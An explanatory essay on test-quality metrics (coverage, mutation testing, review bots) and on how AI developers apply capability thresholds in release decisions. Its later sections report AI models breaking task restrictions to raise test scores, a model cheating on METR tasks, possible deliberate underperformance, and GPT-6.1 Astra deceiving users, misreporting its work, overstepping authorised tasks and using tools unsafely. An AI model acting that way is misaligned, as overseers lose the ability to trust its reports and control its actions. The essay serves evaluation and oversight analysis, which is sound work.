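Mutation testing checks whether tests notice faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. Each copy is a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. For the refund function, three mutants might be:

| Change to the function | Test without checks | Test with two checks | Third check added for day 30 |
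|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only before day 30 | missed | missed | killed |
| Pay nothing to customers who are on time | missed | killed | killed |
| Pay 1 to customers who are late | missed | killed | killed |
| Mutation score | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Code coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. For example, replacing "30 days or fewer" with "fewer than 31 days" changes nothing if the program counts whole days. No general procedure can recognise all such equivalent mutants, so someone has to inspect the surviving mutants or make an assumption about them.

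The assumption about equivalent mutants can decide whether a suite passes. If the tests kill 70 of 100 mutants and 20 of the survivors are equivalent, the score is 70 percent when the equivalent mutants are included and 87.5 percent when they are excluded. In one of the studies below, a tool made 27,565 mutants of Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, and the library's full set of tests killed 17,935. The researchers counted all the survivors as equivalent, which gave the full set a perfect score by definition. If they had counted none as equivalent, the score would have been 65 percent.

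### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used mutants to study five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. From each program's existing tests, they drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 or more tests, with 1,000 suites of each size and 31,000 in all. They then measured how closely the suites' ranking by coverage matched their ranking by mutants killed. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

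Across suites of all sizes, the match between coverage and mutants killed was close, from 0.81 to 0.95 for line coverage. But a suite with more tests usually runs more code and kills more mutants, so size alone could produce this pattern. Among suites of equal size, the match was always weaker. For Apache POI it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from about 0.85 to almost zero.

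The researchers also measured how thoroughly each suite checked the code it ran, by counting only the mutants in that code. In their example, one suite covers 50 percent of the code and kills 80 percent of the mutants there, while another covers 60 percent and kills 70 percent. If mutants are spread evenly, the suites find 40 and 42 percent of all mutants. A third suite that covers 80 percent but kills only 40 percent of the mutants it reaches would find 32 percent. Under Google's bands, the third suite's coverage would be commendable and the second's only acceptable. A similar pattern appeared in a real database program, HSQLDB, where suites with more coverage tended to kill a smaller share of the mutants they reached, even when the researchers ignored suite size.

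Inozemtseva and Holmes found that stricter kinds of coverage, such as the share of a program's branches that the tests follow, gave almost no extra information about a suite's effectiveness. They concluded that coverage helps to find code the tests neglect, but that requiring a fixed level is unlikely to produce an effective suite. They suggested the mutation score as a possible replacement.

In one of the earlier studies they list, effectiveness improved with coverage only after coverage reached 80 percent, and then only slightly. This is rare evidence of a change near 80, but the largest program in that study had 78 lines. Their own suites rarely reached very high coverage, so they could have missed a similar effect. They doubted that such an effect would help most developers, who seldom reach coverage that high.

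In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) argue against comparing test suites of equal size. They say developers write tests to try out a new feature or expose a bug, not to reach a set number such as 100. Random suites of a fixed size therefore don't resemble what a team would write.

They object on statistical grounds that coverage and size rise together, so comparing only suites of the same size necessarily weakens the link between coverage and faults found, whatever the causal relationship. Suppose each new test runs ten new lines and exposes one new fault. Coverage then perfectly predicts the number of faults found. But all suites of 30 tests have the same coverage, so no correlation can be calculated among them.

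Another objection is that some studies record only whether a suite found one particular fault, and a yes-or-no result limits how high an ordinary correlation can go. For a normally distributed score, the maximum is about 0.8 if half of the suites find the fault and 0.58 if 90 percent do. In one case, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could detect a real fault, and a random tenth of the tests included at least one of those 23 about 91 percent of the time. A researcher might call a correlation of 0.5 there moderate, although it would be close to the maximum. This objection undermines a 2018 study of mutants and real faults by Papadakis and colleagues. It has less force against Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured what share of thousands of mutants each suite killed.

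Chen and colleagues then tried a more realistic comparison, with 231 real faults from past versions of Java programs. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it ran code that the tests already kept had not reached. On average, suites built this way detected the real fault more often than randomly chosen suites with the same number of tests.

I think the two results fit together once their questions are separated.

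Uncovered lines are a good guide to which test to add next, as Chen and colleagues found, but total coverage, which a gate uses, is a much weaker guide to how good a suite already is. Both studies used tests that developers had written for their own purposes, which presumably check something, rather than tests written to satisfy a gate. If an engineer facing a deadline writes tests like the first one above, coverage will rise but the suite will find no more faults, so both studies may make coverage look more useful than it would be as a target.

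### Evidence for mutation testing

The evidence for mutants is promising but less clear than the refund example suggests. Chen and colleagues report that a 2014 study of 357 real faults, by Just and colleagues, found that killing mutants was more closely related to finding real faults than coverage was. Papadakis and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two among suites of equal size, but they used the method that Chen and colleagues reject.

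In Chen and colleagues' own experiment, choosing tests by coverage worked as well as or better than choosing the same number by the mutants they killed, until the tests had reached all the code they could. After that, coverage could no longer guide the choice, and choosing by mutants killed worked best. When large suites were trimmed, most of those that kept their full mutation score could still detect the real fault, whereas those trimmed to keep only their coverage lost much of that ability. The suites that kept their mutation score were also substantially larger, so some of their advantage came from having more tests.

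This supports covering the code first and then using mutants to find weak checks, similar to what Google does, but it does not support replacing "80 percent coverage" with "80 percent of mutants". A mutation score is harder to inflate than coverage because a test without checks kills almost no mutants, but an engineer under pressure could still kill the easy mutants and leave the ones in the payment code.

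### Less discussion after automated checks

Many teams use continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a proposed change is called a pull request, and other programmers discuss it before a maintainer merges it into the project. Automated checks could make these reviewers less careful or free them to think about harder problems.

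Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020), in *The silent helper*, studied 685 GitHub projects and found that people discussed pull requests less after the projects adopted Travis-CI, a continuous integration service. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) reports the drop as about one fewer review comment per pull request. A fall in how often programmers revised their pull requests could not explain the drop, so Cassee and colleagues suggest that the service lets people do the same work with less discussion.

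Reviewers may plausibly write fewer comments because the tool makes some unnecessary. They no longer have to write "this doesn't compile" or "you broke the date test" when the author can see a red mark. But a reviewer who sees a green mark and skims the code will also write fewer comments. Suppose reviewers used to leave five comments, one of which the tool could have made. If they now leave four, they may have dropped the redundant comment, or they may have kept it and overlooked a wrong payment. You can't tell which happened from the number of comments, and a careful reviewer who finds nothing leaves none.

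*Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring the effect of a coverage score. It studied 1,194 projects that had adopted bots that post automatic comments on pull requests. The sample was drawn from 4,767 projects, all but eight of which used at least one of two bots that report coverage. The study used a regression discontinuity design, with the adoption date as the cut-off instead of a score. It compared each project's trend in the year before adoption with its trend in the year after, leaving out the 30 days around the change.

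After adopting the bots, maintainers merged more pull requests each month, rejected fewer, and exchanged fewer comments with contributors. In interviews, 12 practitioners said that the bots' comments made the quality of a contribution easier to see and gave maintainers more confidence to merge. That confidence could be justified, if contributors fixed their tests before anyone had to ask, or it could be the start of automation bias. Without a count of the faults that got through, the extra merges are consistent with either explanation.

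If a project installs a bot in the same month that it recruits new maintainers or tightens its rules, the study's method attributes the combined change to the bot. The average decline in discussion also may not hold for a particular team, since a pilot study of two projects found more comments after adoption in one of them. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021), a commentary on an earlier version of the study, adds that the researchers couldn't see email or private messages. Some of the missing conversation may have moved there.

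Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, examined 578,000 records of automated builds and found that successful builds were more likely to attract new participation in a review, which counts against the idea that a green mark simply sends reviewers away. Perhaps reviewers wait for the tests to pass before they spend time on a change. If so, they use a pass to decide when to start, but it is weak evidence of how carefully they then review.

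The innocent explanation is weaker for a coverage gate. A failed test can replace a comment about broken behaviour because it identifies the behaviour, but a report of 82 percent coverage replaces only the question of whether the author wrote tests. The reviewer still has to find out whether those tests check the right things, and a reassuring percentage might tempt her to skip that work.

### Tests and code written by AI

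Programs that write tests, such as EvoSuite, are older than language models. EvoSuite searches for a small set of tests with as much coverage as possible. Chen and colleagues summarise a 2014 study of 250 Java projects by Gopinath and colleagues, which found that coverage was related to mutants killed for both human-written and machine-written tests, but more closely for the human-written ones. The same coverage percentage may therefore mean less when a machine wrote the tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes also doubted that maximising coverage was the best aim for test-writing programs.

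A test-generation tool often has no source for the right answer except the program itself. Suppose an engineer mistakenly stops refunds on day 29 instead of day 30. A tool that runs the function and records its output will write a test requiring that a customer on day 30 receive nothing. Coverage is 100 percent and every test passes. If mutation testing then changes the code in a way that corrects the mistake, the test fails, and the mutation score counts this as a detected fault. Neither coverage nor the mutation score reveals the problem, because neither checks whether the tests' expected results are right.

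A language model can write better tests if someone gives it the refund policy, but it can also produce hundreds of shallow tests in the time an engineer needs for a few good ones. A pass mark protects less when the score becomes easier to inflate, as it did for the vendor whose cost of falsifying a point fell from 10 to 4. The evidence from EvoSuite doesn't show which tendency is stronger with current models. The company could find out for its own code by reintroducing 30 old bugs one at a time and counting how many the model's tests catch. If a suite with 85 percent coverage caught 9 of them and the engineers' older suite with 70 percent caught 15, the gate would favour the worse suite.

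A faulty program is more likely to pass its tests when one model writes both. If the model misreads "up to and including the 30th day", it may make the same error in the program and the tests, and the tests will then pass. Human authors can do this too, which is why a second person reviews their work. The faulty tests in SWE-bench show that even separately written tests can pass a partial fix.

Sonar advises teams to use a gate qualified for "AI Code Assurance" for projects that contain AI-written code. Such a gate might catch more faults, but it also gives reviewers another official pass to rely on. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that they knew had passed a test-based grader. The study had no comparison group of maintainers who didn't know this, so it cannot show how much the knowledge affected their decisions.

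A team with enough pull requests could test whether a green mark makes reviewers miss faults. For a random half of AI-written changes, it could hide the coverage figure and the test results until reviewers had given a first verdict. It would also plant a few known faults in both halves. If reviewers found 12 of 20 planted faults without the green mark and 11 of 20 with it, the team would have little evidence that the mark was doing harm. If they found 12 without it and 4 with it, the team should keep hiding the results until the first verdict is in.

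## Capability thresholds in AI developers' release decisions

Developers of the most capable AI models write down cut-offs before they test a new model for dangerous abilities. Senior staff then decide what to do about the scores, whereas a coverage gate can block a change automatically. Some developers publish both the scores and the decision, so outsiders can compare them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published many of its numerical thresholds. Its Responsible Scaling Policy matches a model's abilities to AI Safety Levels (ASL), which are sets of safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy describes the abilities in words. For example, a model needs the ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Nobody can safely test that directly, so Anthropic tests related skills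 and sets thresholds for those.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes Claude Opus 4 and its tests, distinguishes two kinds of threshold. If a model scores below a rule-out threshold, the developer concludes that it lacks a dangerous capability. If it scores above a rule-in threshold, the developer treats the capability as present. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to run and usually require trials with people.

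A score above a rule-out threshold doesn't show that a model is dangerous. An agent must be able to read order numbers to detect refund fraud, for example, but it may read them perfectly and still miss the fraud. A model that can recognise a test could also score low on purpose. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of checking 1,000 test transcripts for this.

### Claude Opus 4 and a near miss treated as a hit

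Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It tested both on two sets of long virology tasks. A score below 50 percent ruled out concern at the ASL-3 level, a score above 80 percent ruled it in, and anything between required more evaluation. In a separate trial, Anthropic measured uplift, which is how many times better people did on a written planning exercise when they had the model as well as the internet.

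| Test | Lower line | Upper line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, first set | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology, second set | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Uplift trial | 2.8× | 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |

The virology rule has nearly the same structure as the refund company's, but here a high score is a bad result. Opus 4 scored above the upper cut-off on one set and in the middle range on the other.

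Each virology score is the best that the model achieved in five attempts. This scoring would overstate a refund agent's performance, but it is the cautious choice for a dangerous-capability test, because someone who wants to do harm can also try five times. It does change what the lines at 50 and 80 percent mean. In the second set, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a score of 72 percent would mean that the model succeeded on only 22 percent of single attempts, and the two lines would correspond to 13 and 28 percent.

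In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. The measured uplift of 2.53 times was below that limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule the capability out.

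That was sensible with so few people. If the internet-only group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been 2.86, above the line, and the reported margin around that group's average was 13 points either way. The upper line, an uplift of five times, was impossible to reach once the internet-only group had scored 25 percent, because even perfect plans from everyone else would have produced an uplift of only four times. Anthropic had also set an alternative upper line, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which a group could have reached if it meant a score of 80 percent.

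Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of applying the policy, made the final decision. They had a report from the team that ran the tests and a critique by a second internal team. They released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and said they had not determined whether it needed them.

Sonnet 4 was in the middle zone on both virology sets, but Anthropic released it with the lower ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic's additional evidence included the model's uplift of 1.70 and the opinion of outside experts, who found it clearly weaker than Opus 4. The uplift figure may be too low because Anthropic measured it on an earlier version that it thought was probably less capable.

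For Opus 4, then, the developer used 2.8 as a reference point and made a stricter decision than the threshold required. That caution makes sense because unnecessary safeguards cost money and block some harmless requests, whereas missing ones could contribute to mass deaths. In terms of the refund company's calculation, L is far larger than B. A company that overrides its thresholds only to be more cautious keeps all the protection they were meant to give. The next decision was harder to justify in this way.

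### Claude Opus 4.5 and a score of 0.604

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, covers a higher capability level called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. One test for ruling this out was a suite of short research tasks, scored as a weighted average with partial credit. A score below 0.6 would make Anthropic confident that the model had not reached the level, and a score above 0.6 would lead it to look more closely.

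Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, but given the sampling error in any such score, it could as easily have scored 0.596. Anthropic followed its rule by looking more closely, and concluded that the model had not reached the level. That conclusion now depended on the quality of the closer look.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The tests consisted of tasks a junior researcher might do in a day, but the job also requires investigating problems, working with colleagues and staying on course for weeks. It expected Opus 4.5 to fail at those. None of 18 staff members who had examined the model thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also noted that the model had "just barely reached" the thresholds.

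The last reason has some merit. If 0.6 was a cautious line, a model just above it is probably still some way from the real danger, and a difference of 0.004 from the threshold should not change anyone's mind very much. But Opus 4.5 passed some other thresholds by much more than "just barely". On another suite, it made a program for training a small language model 16.5 times faster, against a threshold of 4, and another piece of code up to 252 times faster, against a threshold of 100. It stayed below the threshold on some other tasks, such as the harder part of building a compiler, where it passed 69 percent of the tests and needed 90.

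Anthropic therefore relied heavily on the survey. It had recruited participants mainly from the 30 employees who used its coding tool most, and they spent over two hours evaluating the model on their own work. The survey's rule-out threshold required that fewer than half of the participants believed the model could replace a junior researcher and that their median estimate of its boost to productivity was below three times. The median estimate was a 100 percent improvement, or twice the usual output. The mean was 220 percent, or 3.2 times the usual output, so the model would have failed if Anthropic had used the mean.

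Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the survey's threshold was far too lenient. He argued that even if only a quarter of the staff thought the model could do the job, there would be a substantial chance that it could. Under Anthropic's rule, the company could still have ruled out the capability if eight of the 18 had said the model could do the job.

An example with invented error rates supports him. In it, half of the staff would say yes to a model that could do the job, and one in 20 would wrongly say yes to a model that couldn't. If they judged independently, eight yeses out of 18 would be more than 100,000 times as likely with a capable model as with an incapable one. Under the same assumptions, the actual result of no yeses is strong evidence that the model was not capable. So the threshold was poor, but it didn't affect this decision. A better criticism of the result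 is that colleagues share opinions and that two hours is a short time to judge whether a model can manage weeks of work. Greenblatt wanted participants to have had access for at least one or two weeks, and he wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions.

### Dropped tests and a second near miss

Anthropic also stopped using two versions of the code-speed test that prohibited certain ways of speeding up the code. The software that ran the test kept prompting the model to improve its solution, and recent Claude models often responded by breaking the restrictions. The grader accepted these solutions, so the scores measured both skill and willingness to disobey, and Anthropic no longer considered them reliable.

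Leaving out a faulty test is reasonable, and METR had the same difficulty when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks. But on a dangerous-capability test, the scores a developer discards for rule-breaking will usually be high, so discarding them makes the model look safer. Anthropic could have fixed the grader to reject forbidden solutions and rerun the tests. The choice probably made little difference here, since Anthropic reports that recent models already reached the top scores on these versions and Opus 4.5 had passed the threshold on the unrestricted version.

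A second uplift trial tested Opus 4.5 against the next level for biological weapons. The participants had doctorates, and Anthropic had registered in advance that an uplift of more than two times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be an important signal. The uplift was 1.97 times, with an average of 5.8 critical failures. The published scores imply that the group without the model averaged about 0.339. If it had averaged 0.334, the uplift would have reached 2.

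The length of the trial may matter as much as the model. Participants had four days, compared with two in the same trial of Opus 4, and the extra time also helped the group without the model. Anthropic rightly compared each assisted group with its own control group, but a ratio of 2 may not mean the same thing after four days as after two.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed this level either, though it admitted that the conclusion was less clear than it would have liked. An earlier near miss, 2.53 against a threshold of 2.8, had led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, but 1.97 against 2 did not. Critical failures don't explain the difference, since every participant in the Opus 4 trial had made them too. The next level of safeguards would presumably have cost more, which could make a company slower to adopt them as a precaution. Anthropic may also have had better reasons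 to doubt that a written plan at this higher level would succeed in practice.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the thresholds that changed

By the time Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, many of the automated tests could no longer rule anything out, because the model exceeded their thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model, published in February 2026, shows what happened to each threshold.

| Test | Rule for Opus 4.5 | Result | Rule for Opus 4.6 | Result |
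|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research suite | closer look above 0.6 | 0.604 | unchanged | 0.612 |
| 45 hard programming problems | more than half solved | 21 | unchanged | 21.2 |
| Staff survey | ruled out if under half say yes and median boost is below 3× | 0 of 18; 2× | no threshold set beforehand | 0 of 16; 2× |
| Critical failures in the expert trial | signal if below 4.5 | 5.8 | signal if below 1.8 | 6.6 |

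The change from 4.5 to 1.8 critical failures made the rule more lenient, because a model now has to help people avoid more mistakes before it triggers a warning. Anthropic said it had consulted experts and that the lower figure better reflected the obstacles people would meet outside a written exercise. That may well be true, since one critical failure can be enough to ruin a plan. The change didn't affect Opus 4.6, whose result of 6.6 was above both thresholds. But a later model with an average of 3 would have triggered a warning under the old threshold and won't under the new one. Developers should be free to correct a bad threshold, but outsiders will trust the correction more if it comes before a model gets close to the old one.

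Some thresholds, such as the virology lines at 50 and 80 percent, remained but lost their importance. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.90, and Anthropic described the 0.79 as at the upper threshold, but it was slightly below. The score did not affect the choice of safeguards, since the model was going to have the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. Its predecessor had scored 0.845 on the same tasks, so Opus 4.6 looked slightly less dangerous on them, although it was better at most things.

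For AI research, the decision now rested mainly on the survey. Anthropic surveyed 16 staff, this time deliberately including people who were not heavy users. It asked whether Opus 4.6 could more likely than not replace an entry-level researcher, given up to three months of work on the surrounding software. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

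Anthropic then contacted all five who had said yes. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Further discussion showed that each had either used an easier or different standard or become more pessimistic. Anthropic reported the result as none out of 16.

The follow-up was reasonable but one-sided. Staff who said no could also have misunderstood the question, and some might have become more optimistic after a conversation. Anthropic could have spoken to five of them too, just as an auditor of the refund suite needs to recheck both passes and failures. When their employer asks about an alarming answer, people may also find it easier to withdraw it than to defend it.

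The revision greatly changed what the answers implied. With the same invented error rates as before, five yeses out of 16 would be about 86 times as likely with a capable model as with an incapable one, while none out of 16 would be strong evidence that the model was incapable. Five is also more than the quarter that Greenblatt had said would be worrying. The revision showed that the answers depended heavily on how people understood the question. Because the question was about what the model could do in three months, the first answers didn't show that five people thought it had already reached the level.

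Greenblatt had asked for a lower threshold in the survey. Anthropic set no threshold, and wrote that it would expect many yes answers from most parts of the company if a model had reached the capability level. But it described the question more precisely than before, and the wider choice of participants was probably an improvement.

Anthropic acknowledged that the rule-out was more tenuous than for any earlier model and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". With experimental software, the model made code 427 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic associates with about 40 hours of expert work. With the standard software, it made code 190 times faster. Even when a threshold applies to the model alone, the result can therefore depend on the tools testers use.

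Anthropic's staff also used Opus 4.6 to repair the testing software and analyse results while they were short of time. They found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own and thought the risk was small, but they warned that people under time pressure might accept test changes they don't fully understand.

The scores did have one practical effect. After Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future leading model that was clearly more capable, and to write each one to the standard that AI R&D-4 would require. It published one for Opus 4.6. Which side of the threshold the model was on became less important, because Anthropic had done some of the work that a positive finding would have required. Such a report is also more useful than a statement that 0.612 wasn't high enough to matter, because readers can examine its argument.

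### From thresholds to overall judgement

Later in February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy. The first model it assessed under this version was Claude Mythos Preview, and *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of that model's system card, lists the main changes. Anthropic puts less weight on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on assessing overall risk. It regularly publishes risk reports covering all its models, and if a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must discuss how that affects the previous report.

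Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its most capable model and reported much higher scores on many tests than Opus 4.6, but did not make it generally available. A comment under the forum post *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think* quotes Anthropic's statement that this decision did not stem from the requirements of its scaling policy. This could mean that the policy had failed to stop a model that even Anthropic thought too risky to release widely. The commenter preferred another interpretation, that the model posed specific threats the policy was not meant to cover. A threshold policy covers only the dangers it has thresholds for, and in February Anthropic's still had no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

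The main conclusion of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) is that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of Anthropic's most capable model. If Anthropic has already assessed the stronger model and found suitable safeguards, a weaker one should need nothing more. But if Anthropic underestimated the risk from the stronger model, it would repeat the mistake with the weaker one.

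Comparing each model only with the last can also conceal gradual change. If each model were 3 percent more capable than the one before, no single step might seem significant, but ten steps would add up to a 34 percent increase. Anthropic worried about this with a test of creative biology, on which scores rose from 0.488 to 0.524 and then 0.603 over three models. It couldn't say what score would be dangerous, and it declined to treat the small improvements as strong evidence of safety, because a series of small gains can cross an important threshold unnoticed.

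Anthropic argues for using judgement on the grounds that fixed tests measure the wrong part of the job. It expected that models would soon solve every well-defined short task that an expert can do, yet still be unable to work with colleagues over months. It thought that building a representative set of long research tasks might cost more and reveal less than observing how much a model speeds up work inside the company. In biology, it already relied on experts because it knew too little about possible attackers to translate a score into a level of danger. This is in effect an argument about construct validity, and results from Opus 4.6 provide some support for it. The model exceeded most of the test thresholds, but Anthropic found that it failed to complete a significant number of real research tasks that a new human researcher would have found straightforward.

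Judgement replaced test scores just as the scores stopped being reassuring. This could happen even in an honest company, because people look harder for faults in a test when they dislike its result. The tests may also really have been too easy, as any rule-out test becomes once models improve. Both explanations fit the same scores, so an outsider can tell them apart only by examining the evidence behind the judgement.

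Greenblatt thought Anthropic was probably right that Opus 4.5 had not reached the higher levels. He based this largely on the capabilities of earlier models, METR's measurements and assumptions about how Anthropic had carried out its tests. He would have been much less sure if he had only had the system card. He attributed the weakness of the system card's evidence partly to Anthropic and partly to the difficulty of the problem, and thought Anthropic was probably still doing better than other companies. He suggested that Anthropic use research tasks that take a person a week or two, get more outside review of the biology tests, and say plainly where it was only making its best guess. Longer tasks would restore a useful threshold until models could do those too.

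An outside review of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, found similar problems. Anthropic had concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, and the reviewers agreed that this was likely. However, the conclusion depended on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons.

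The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had understated the model's ability. They estimated that the people the model was compared with had two to ten times its resources. A budget that small could make a dangerous model look safe, so they asked Anthropic to give the model more computing time or to show how its score changed with the budget.

They were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of its conclusions about chemical and biological weapons, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks. An independent check matters more once a company relies on judgement, because an outsider can see that 0.604 is more than 0.6 but cannot tell from a summary whether experts were right to find a plan unconvincing. If the details are too dangerous to publish, a trusted outsider can read them in private and report whether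 they support the conclusion.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in how it reported its work to them.

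Anthropic's thresholds concerned what a model could do, whereas OpenAI's bar concerned how a model behaved, so a high score on OpenAI's test would have been a good sign. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

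Neither Jain's quoted statement nor any of these reports gives a number for the bar. OpenAI does test the relevant behaviour, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model released earlier that month, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deception of users. But the announcement does not show whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed a fixed score on such tests or whether managers judged the results as a whole not good enough. Outsiders can work out only that, if the standard had not changed since the release of GPT-6 Astra, it must lie somewhere between the behaviour of the two models.

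Jain also described a trade-off in which a model that stops to ask permission at every difficulty can seem lazy, while one that persists can go too far. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so averaging the two qualities could have hidden the problem. OpenAI rejected the new model for its behaviour on authorisation and honesty, and so in effect applied a separate minimum to them, whether or not it had written one down.

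An unpublished bar, like a secret test case, is harder to aim for, and it leaves managers free to respond to unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour. But OpenAI's own engineers presumably know their tests, so secrecy mainly keeps the number from outsiders, who cannot check whether OpenAI applies the same standard to its next model, which it plans to build from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. A company could lower an unpublished bar without outsiders noticing. People can criticise Anthropic's change from 4.5 to 1.8 critical failures because Anthropic published both numbers.

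The decision does show that a company can use judgement to hold back a product it wanted to sell. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for this, noting that the announcement came just before its annual developer event and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He still thinks it negligent to leave such decisions to private companies, since they gain from having the best model on the market and a competitor might not show the same restraint. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

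A government would face the same choice between numbers and judgement. It could require a minimum score, which companies would aim for, or it could let its own experts decide, which would make its decisions harder to predict. Unlike the companies, it would have no product to sell. It could also require companies to state their thresholds before testing, report every score and explain each departure from the rule. Anthropic has done much of this voluntarily, and critics could find the weaknesses in its survey because it had published them.
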